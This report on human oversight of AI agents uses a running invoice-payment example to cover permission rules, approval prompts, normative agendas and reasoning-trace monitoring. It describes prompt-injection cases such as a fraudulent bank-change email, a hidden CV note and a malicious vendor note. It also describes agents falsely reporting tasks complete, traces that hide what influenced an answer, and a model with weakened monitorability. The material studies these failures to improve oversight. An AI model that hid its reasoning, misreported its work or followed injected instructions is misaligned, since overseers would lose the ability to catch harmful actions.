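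Some prohibitions meant to be absolute are easier to bypass than others. The Vermont guidance states that users cannot re-allow anything an administrator has denied in Claude Code's central settings. Anthropic uses the term "hard denies" for actions its automated reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Hard denies work only if the reviewer recognises the action, and a user can still bypass them by leaving the reviewed mode or running the command by hand.

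Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some idea of how often recognition fails. In Yan's prototype, a language model read tool descriptions and sorted the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Many of the test tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rate could be lower on everyday tools. But nobody had tried to disguise the tools, and doing so would probably raise the error rate.

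### Requests the model may not follow

Written instructions remain common partly because they can express things that no permission rule can. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidate passages. Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce the whole rule in 4.4% of cases by the strictest standard and about 16% by the loosest.

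The examples show why the share is so low. "Do not run rails credentials" names one command, which a deny rule can block. "Never commit secrets or tokens" depends on a file's contents, which Claude Code's built-in controls do not inspect. Other rules depend on a condition, such as publishing a package only when cutting a release. Blocking all publishing would also block the releases.

A team can write its own code to enforce a rule, so these percentages do not measure how many projects are unprotected. Yan's search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. The more important finding for oversight is that a developer who writes such a rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Yan suggests that the software mark each rule as enforced or advisory.

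Instructions can still help. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But their effect may weaken over a long run. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites earlier research in which coding agents became less likely to follow rules as they generated more code in a session. If the same holds for invoices, the agent might be less likely to follow an instruction at step 131 than at step 5.

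### Testing permissions before a run

A company can test before deployment whether an agent needs all its permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. If the invoice agent still paid every genuine invoice after losing permission to edit bank details, the accountant would have good reason to remove that permission permanently.

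Aletheia is designed to catch instruction files in which an attacker has asked for excessive permissions. In its evaluation, it flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which is fast and cheap enough for routine use. But the results of this kind of test depend on which tasks someone chooses for it. A permission that the agent needs once a year will look unnecessary if the test leaves out the annual task.

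### The normative agenda

These limits restrict what an agent can do, but they give it little help with an action that it is permitted to take but should not. In September 2026 Baum and colleagues proposed a broader kind of design oversight, which they call anticipatory. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes a "normative agenda", a set of conditions that she expects the agent to work under and will later judge it by.

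Their main example is the secretary agent that gradually turns away a research leader's students. Her agenda for it would have four kinds of content:

- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue and what comes first when aims conflict. She might ask it to protect her writing time, but to put urgent requests from her group ahead of that.
- **Authorisation boundaries** settle which actions, data and people are in scope. The agent might be free to decline meetings but not to send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
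- **Considerations** are the values and commitments the agent should weigh when no rule decides the matter. One would be that supervising students is a central part of her job.
- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions for escalation, which means handing a decision to a person. A second refusal to the same student within a month could be one.

The leader's commitment to her students is a distal reason, and a full slot on Tuesday is a proximal one. If the agent declines ten students in a week, each because the slot they wanted was taken, it has responded correctly to ten proximal reasons. But its agenda didn't specify that refusing ten students matters more than refusing ten journalists, so the agent had no basis for moving a journalist's appointment to make room.

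Baum and colleagues add a case in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each of whom has a sensible reason to want it. Any one exchange might be acceptable, but together they spread confidential work far more widely than the leader would permit.

A human secretary would probably learn these things by working in the group and being corrected in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot reliably learn them in either way, so the leader has to state her commitments explicitly. They may underestimate how much a language model learns from its training text, which presumably includes the idea that professors owe their students time. But the text cannot include how this professor ranks her students against her funder's deadlines.

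Nobody could write all this down in one attempt, so Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of three phases. During specification, the leader writes the agenda and can test a draft on simulated messages. During runtime, the agent acts under that agenda. During inspection, she reads the week's decisions as a set, notices who was turned away, and realises that she had taken a commitment to students for granted without writing it down. She adds it, and the agent uses the revised agenda the next week.

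The cycle suits small, repeated harms. Some students are turned away in the first week while the leader is still learning, but she can apologise and find them another time. The cycle suits the payment at step 131 much less well, because inspection comes after the money has left. For that kind of action, the first version of the agenda has to be right or involve a person.

An agenda also needs something to make the agent act on it. Baum and colleagues name three ways to do this: training the model to respond to reasons, building restrictions into the agent's decision process, and setting outside limits such as sandboxes and monitors. An organisation can have a system enforce many authorisation boundaries. The considerations, which distinguish an agenda from a list of permissions, are the hardest part to guarantee. They will mostly remain requests, because deciding whether a refusal neglects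 a student takes judgement.

### The case for design as the main place of control

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for oversight through design in combat, where people most often demand a human in the loop. Writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, he imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or a family, and have to judge which from weak cues, such as how it is moving and what it is near.

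Santoro disputes the common view that someone on the spot should make that judgement. If the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for overriding the system.

He adds that any method of deciding will miss some threats and attack some innocent people, and that reducing one error tends to increase the other. In his view, the balance is a matter for military doctrine, law and political accountability, and leaders should settle it in advance. An operator with seconds to decide will not settle it consistently. The invoice company has a milder version of this problem. It should set a policy on how many genuine payments it will delay to stop one fraud, so that the accountant doesn't have to decide again at every prompt.

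Santoro still wants people to watch the system while it operates for signs of general failure, such as a drift in its pattern of targets, without having to second-guess each strike. Gaube and colleagues likewise suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents, and that such systems might also need guardrails set before deployment.

Santoro provides no measurements, and his argument depends heavily on the premise that the operator knows no more than the system does. That premise may hold for someone watching the same drone footage under the same time pressure, but it doesn't hold for the accountant, who can call the supplier on a number she already had. A person with time and an independent source of information can make a live decision using facts that were unavailable to the designers. Santoro's argument is convincing for decisions that are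 fast, frequent and based on shared data, but much weaker for an €18,400 payment that could wait until the afternoon.

### New situations and incomplete agendas

The obvious objection to settling decisions in advance is that the agent will meet cases nobody foresaw. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that people handle surprises well, but it does not show that rules do. A bad rule also repeats the same mistake in every run, while a hundred operators would at least make different mistakes.

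Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, because a new fact can change what a sensible rule implies. The leader might reasonably let her agent decline unsolicited media requests, but that permission should lapse if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. She could not have listed every such exception beforehand, so they propose that the agent escalate when it is uncertain or the case is unfamiliar.

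But someone also has to write the trigger before the run, and the agent has to notice that it applies. The email at step 84 looked like routine business, so a trigger for "anything suspicious" would probably have missed it. A trigger for any change of bank details would have caught it without any judgement by the model. Designers can therefore prepare for an event without knowing its details, as long as someone has thought of that type of event.

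Baum and colleagues distinguish four causes of an agenda's failure. In a specification failure, the person left out something her role required. In a translation failure, the system could not turn the agenda into a form the agent could use, and in a compliance failure, the agent did not act on the agenda. An inspection failure usually means that nobody compared the results with the agenda, though sometimes the records are too poor to allow it.

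All four causes look the same to the student, but they matter because different people are answerable for them. If the leader never mentioned her students, she is responsible for the omission. If she mentioned them and the agent ignored the information, Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable.

### Careless settings

Design oversight also assumes that people choose their settings with some care, and many do not. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

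Users also had quicker ways to remove the checks. About 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to promote its automated reviewer, which disables the broadest allow-rules while it is active. The figures show how users set permissions, not whether accidents followed, and a broad rule may be reasonable inside a tight sandbox. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that users weighed the risk when they set a permission rule.

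The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) shows how such a configuration comes about. Its author allows all shell commands except three versions of one that would wipe the disk or home folder. He could also block the commands that release software to customers, but instead relies on what he calls "workflow discipline", meaning he expects the agent not to release anything unless he asks. He still requires approval for Slack messages, because he cannot edit or delete them once they are sent.

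Even careful people can misunderstand an agent's controls. When Yan checked the study's own reference table of Claude Code's controls against the official documentation, one entry described a setting as restricting the agent to certain folders when it actually grants access to more. Yan also notes that a list of allowed websites blocks nothing unless the developer turns on a second setting. A developer could easily write the list, see no error and believe the agent was confined.

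People who are not developers tend to avoid setting firm rules in advance. In Yan's experiment on user-written policies, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions until the run.

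Yan found that people who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with about 60% in a group that had to approve every action individually. The rule-writers had approved most of the actions that got through, 133 of them, at a prompt. Their "allow" rules let through only 15.

The comparison has weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and an action that goes beyond a request is not necessarily harmful. For example, one such action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and everyone in the rule-writing group who received a prompt approved it. "Ask" may also have been a sensible answer from people who could not yet tell what the assistant would want to delete or buy. Even so, a policy made up mostly of "ask" leaves most decisions until after the agent starts.

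### Whether control in advance is an illusion

Baum and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that a company could write an impressive agenda and file an inspection report every month without changing how its agent behaves. They call this "oversight theatre" and reply that three features of their account make it easier to identify. A real agenda gives reasons that someone can question, unlike a checklist. Real inspection examines whole trajectories instead of merely storing records. And the person in charge still has to answer for harm, even if her paperwork is complete.

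They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, and that it helps only if somebody outside the arrangement looks. A company that treats inspection as a ritual has little reason to invite anyone. The tracking condition does suggest a more direct check. The research leader could delete the line about students and rerun a week of old messages in a simulation. If the agent turned away just as many students with the line as without it, the line was not controlling anything.

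The cycle also takes time, because someone has to read trajectories regularly, revise the agenda and keep the two consistent. Baum and colleagues expect a person without good tools and time set aside for the work to fail at it, even if the system is sound. Agents can also make inspection harder. In a red-teaming study cited by Baum and colleagues, where researchers deliberately tried to make working agents fail, some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not.

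For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues conclude that the organisation should postpone deployment rather than accept weaker oversight, unless someone can express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's trajectories against it and make revisions take effect. They think current systems probably fall short. The organisation could also postpone only part of the deployment. The research leader, for example, could have her agent draft refusals but send them herself until a few weeks of drafts had shown her what her agenda left out.

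## Do people catch harmful actions when an agent asks for approval?

Requiring an accountant to approve an agent's large payments protects the company only if the accountant refuses the bad ones. In two small experiments, people with no other task refused about half of an agent's unwanted actions. In a much larger experiment, where a single dangerous command appeared among routine prompts, participants refused it about one time in seven.

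### How an approval prompt works

An approval prompt starts with a tool call that the model has requested but the harness has not yet run. At step 131, the call specifies the bank's payment tool, the sum and the account number. The payment is above the accountant's €5,000 limit, so the harness pauses the run and shows her a short request for approval to pay the supplier.

Products differ in when they ask for approval. Claude Code by default asks before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Other systems let a model decide when to ask. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and handles files. Its instructions tell a model to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as a purchase or an email, but not for an ordinary search. The model should also ask when it is unsure, which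 is cautious for any single action but leads to more prompts.

A person asked for approval can usually do more than approve or reject. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) describes how LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the state of a paused run and lets the person approve, reject or edit the proposed call. Claude Code also offers "don't ask again", which turns one answer into a standing rule.

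If the accountant approves, the harness makes the payment and the run continues. If she refuses, the harness blocks the payment and typically reports the refusal to the model, which then chooses its next action. The model might ask her what is wrong, move on to another invoice or look for another way to pay the same one.

Her approval should also apply only to the call she saw. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that a coding agent's harness can execute a different action from the one the user approved. They recommend checking again if any detail changes after the review.

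### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of how people answer permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

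The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
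| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the software reviewer missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of the reviewer's. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Perhaps the commands that the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognise. This result rests on only six catches, though, and a person with information that the reviewer lacks, such as an accountant who can telephone the supplier, might catch more.

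Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than following the same people over time. Part of the fall may be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can hardly explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command that appeared early.

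### How far the result applies

The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they may have read deletion commands less carefully than a developer whose only copy of a project is on the machine. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more alert, or it could have reassured them that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each session had only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment could not show whether people become more careful after catching one.

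It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, calls them "paid developers". A professional software tester may not recognise every command that would alarm a developer.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result as a reason to make the automated reviewer the default. Its role as the vendor offers some reassurance, but it does not say how many different commands it used, and a reviewer that recognises a few obvious dangers may do worse on others. In March, Anthropic had reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It called the switch to automated review "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August experiment measured how the average tester behaved,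 so it does not show how well a careful person would do.

Willison, a software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the article's claim that Claude Code now resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. People did better in the two nearest comparisons, both smaller studies. Those who had to approve every action in Yan's simulated day blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

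In both studies, answering prompts was the participants' only task, and unwanted actions were common, making up half of the requests in the second. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work and saw only one bad prompt per session. Those conditions are closer to how people use agents, and they probably explain much of why the testers did worse. But the studies also differ in their participants, their prompts and what they counted as harmful, so the difference in results can't be attributed to rarity alone.

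### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March article. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the two articles may have counted differently.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most of the actions are safe. If five of 1,000 prompts involve harmful actions, an overseer who refused only those five would approve 99.5%. The approval rate also doesn't show whether an overseer caught the harmful actions. Someone who refused all five and 25 harmless ones would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 30 harmless actions and approved all five harmful ones. To tell these overseers apart, someone has to know which actions were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

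The testers also refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, more than four times the 3% refusal rate for prompts in ordinary use. The two groups are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at least some testers were reading the prompts. The 97% approval rate in ordinary use shows that prompts rarely change the outcome, since the approved actions would have gone ahead without them.

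Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan arrives before the work begins, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what she wanted, whereas a shell command arrives in the middle of something else and may take technical knowledge to judge.

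But agents may also propose bad plans more often than bad commands, and rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working, and the results fit this explanation. About 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, both of which a plan can reveal. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in its plan.

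### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue both lead people to approve too much. Research in aviation and task monitoring, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that automation bias takes two forms. People overlook a problem that the system fails to flag, or they follow its advice when it is wrong. The accountant would show the first form if she assumed that the account number was fine because the agent had raised no concern. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect the first prompt of the day, so it might help explain why so many testers approved the dangerous command early on.

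Approval fatigue, by contrast, grows with the number of prompts. It is partly tiredness and partly habit, because a person who has approved forty harmless actions has learned that approving is usually right. Rest would relieve the tiredness but might not undo the habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a further stage in which reviewers disengage and may eventually lose the skills they need for oversight.

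Engineers knew long before AI agents that people struggle to keep watching for rare events. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An approval prompt interrupts people, so they know a decision is due, but they may not notice that this prompt is different from the last forty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's work to agents and argues that oversight matters most in the rare cases that automation leaves people least prepared to handle.

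Computer security warnings are a closer parallel to approval prompts. A 2012 study cited by Hossain and colleagues found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed Android apps. In a 2010 field experiment, people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. A large 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design. So people learn to ignore warnings that look routine, though they don't ignore every warning, and an agent's approval prompts look much the same whether or not the action is safe.

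*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how habits formed over months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. But in the same projects, approvals of code written by people were flat or falling.

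Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviewing a pull request is also slower than answering a prompt, and even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes.

Developers who read code carefully do not necessarily read approval prompts carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared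 with 43% of those who had not. Heavier users may hear of more problems and also click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked what the developers had approved.

Such habits may partly be a way of rationing attention. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource. It argues that a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the person is worn out when the dangerous action arrives. The argument is based on a model of fatigue and has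 not been tested on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

### When attention is not the problem

A person can also read a prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action, because they may lack the expertise to judge it. A developer might immediately recognise that a command would erase a shared project's history, but an accountant probably wouldn't. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, which may have helped people without a software background refuse as many as they did.

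However, expertise does not guarantee protection. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to complete with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, choosing a job candidate, a hidden note in a CV had biased the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed any attack. In some scenarios, technical experts were more easily deceived than other participants, apparently because they trusted the agent's visible process and paid less attention to what it produced. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the person's work and be easy to verify. For example, an accountant is more likely to check a changed bank account if the supplier's old telephone number is on the screen.

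The approval prompt may also fail to show the harm, as at step 131. Hossain and colleagues designed their study around this problem. In their main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains malicious instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file. It then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

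The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
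| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor, and left the person to decide whether that was acceptable. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organising it helped further was uncertain, since the plausible range for the difference in unsafe approvals included zero. Organising it showed no sign of helping when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

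The better prompt also took about twice as long to answer as the short one. Over forty payments, the accountant would spend about 22 minutes on prompts instead of 11, so giving her the missing information could worsen her fatigue. Even when the prompt stated the consequence, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe. In real work, where harmful requests are rare, people might well approve a larger share of them.

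A company could find out which problem it has by using Anthropic's method and occasionally showing the accountant a fake payment that the bank will never receive. If she refuses it in the morning but approves a similar one after forty prompts, she needs fewer prompts. If she reads it carefully, approves it and cannot see what was wrong, she needs training or a colleague who knows more. If she refuses it only when the prompt includes the email from step 84, the company should change the prompt.

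## Can people follow an agent's reasoning while it works?

Suppose the agent's reasoning trace appears on the accountant's screen during the run. After the agent opens the email at step 84, the trace reads, "The supplier has changed banks, so I will update the record." The payment is still 47 steps away, so she has plenty of time to stop it. But the trace has to mention the email, and she has to notice that line among everything else on the screen.

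### What appears on the screen

A person watching an agent work may see the raw trace, a summary of it, a plan, a log of actions or some combination of these, but each of them omits some information.

| What she sees | On the invoice run | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Everything the model writes before it changes the ledger | Influences that the model never put into words |
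| Summary of the trace | "Updating supplier records" | The reason for the update |
| Plan | "Enter all invoices, then pay them" | Anything the agent learns after writing the plan |
| Log of actions | Opened email, changed account number, prepared payment | Why the agent took each action |

Products differ in which of these they show. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often expose the raw trace. Young (2026) collected traces from 12 of them for *Lie to Me*. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the raw trace. Claude Code shows users plans for approval and the commands that need their permission to run.

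One safety argument for withholding raw traces from users is that showing them would put pressure on developers to train their models to write traces that look safe, which could make the traces less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but they also point out that users who could see traces could report problems in them. They make no recommendation either way.

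Summaries are also easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood the reasoning, and the median rating was 3.46 for raw traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 and 4.55 for summaries. However, a clear summary of the invoice run could easily omit the email.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. But even if the invoice agent followed its plan exactly, it could still pay the fraudster, because it wrote the plan before anyone had read the email.

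### Reading speed

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes about 2,700 words a minute. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so the model writes about 11 times faster than a person can read, and ten minutes of continuous output would take nearly two hours to read. Three agents running at once would produce text about 34 times faster than one person could read it.

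The 60-token figure is an assumption, and actual speeds vary with the model and the service running it. Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. If the invoice agent wrote for only a quarter of the run, its average would fall to 675 words a minute, still almost three times her reading speed. She could keep up only if it wrote less than about 9% of the time.

In Young's measurements, the median trace for a single multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens in the tersest model to 3,818 in the wordiest. A person would need between two and a half and 12 minutes to read traces of those lengths. At 60 tokens a second, the wordiest model would write its trace in about a minute. An agent may reason much less before a routine action, but even 50 words a step would come to 10,000 words over the invoice run, or about 42 minutes of reading.

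A supervisor could skim an agent's reasoning trace if she knew which parts mattered. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing errors in traces looked in different places. Some checked the initial plan, others the main assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many found the traces too long and poorly structured to get a coherent picture from them. Some checked steps using web searches or their own knowledge, which takes time that a live supervisor may not have.

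### Whether the trace reports what drove the action

A trace is faithful if it describes what drove the model's answer or action. Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it, since they have no complete record of the model's reasoning to compare the trace with.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether reasoning traces disclose what influenced a model's answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would acknowledge that. As Young reports the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's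 length was not evidence of its faithfulness.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models in 2026. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the traces acknowledged the hint about 70% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice its earlier score, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement, so these figures don't show that models have become more faithful. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%.

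The type of hint mattered too. The model acknowledged a hint in its traces 79% of the time when the hint came from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of the time when the hint was a claim that it had chosen the same answer before. The email at step 84 looks like ordinary business information, unlike either of these hints, so the hint tests don't show how often a model would mention it when preparing the payment.

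Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only an agent's final message may miss an influence that the trace shows.

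A confident tone is also not a reliable sign that the reasoning is sound. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict when small models had made a mistake. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model expressed high confidence while the probe detected a likely error. The accountant sees only the model's wording and has no access to the internal activity that the probe reads.

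### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

Overseers may not need to see all of the agent's reasoning. If a trace omits most of what influenced a payment but includes one sentence about the changed account, that sentence is enough to prompt a telephone call. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the trace or the actions, and it can be high even when the trace is partly unfaithful.

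Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces may reveal misbehaviour. One is that on hard tasks, models need to write down intermediate results and read them back, because most current models can do only a limited amount of sequential work internally before producing the next token. If a harmful plan is complicated enough, part of it should therefore appear in the trace.

The other is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. Models that followed malicious instructions on web pages have written things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This habit is useful but less dependable, since training could weaken it without making the model worse at its work.

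The argument from necessity gives the accountant little protection, because changing a bank account number takes hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions won't require much reasoning. Even when a model does need to write out its reasoning, the relevant part may not be visible. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring was imperfect even on questions where two small models chose the hinted answer only when they could write out their reasoning.

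OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Researchers compare monitors that see only the trace, only the actions or the whole trajectory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test. In the first, researchers change the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify steps that the model must have taken, such as using a particular theorem. In the third, it has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

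*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines its main score, g-mean², as the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. If a monitor catches 80% of the runs with misbehaviour and clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero, because it clears none of the good ones, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

The score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is, but rarity matters a great deal to the person receiving the alerts. If one run in 1,000 were bad, the monitor that scored 0.72 would raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 runs and still miss the bad run a fifth of the time.

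In these evaluations, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. But the monitors were language models, which can read thousands of words in seconds. A longer trace may make the important sentence harder for a person to find.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define two measures of a model's reasoning trace. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found both to be high in several leading models, but they used a language model rather than people to do the scoring, so the results only estimate what people could follow.

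### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace and better at controlling what the trace contained.

Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed. In some tests it largely closed at longer lengths, but in others it persisted. On one set of health questions, planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to it. The hint tests measure the same kind of unfaithfulness.

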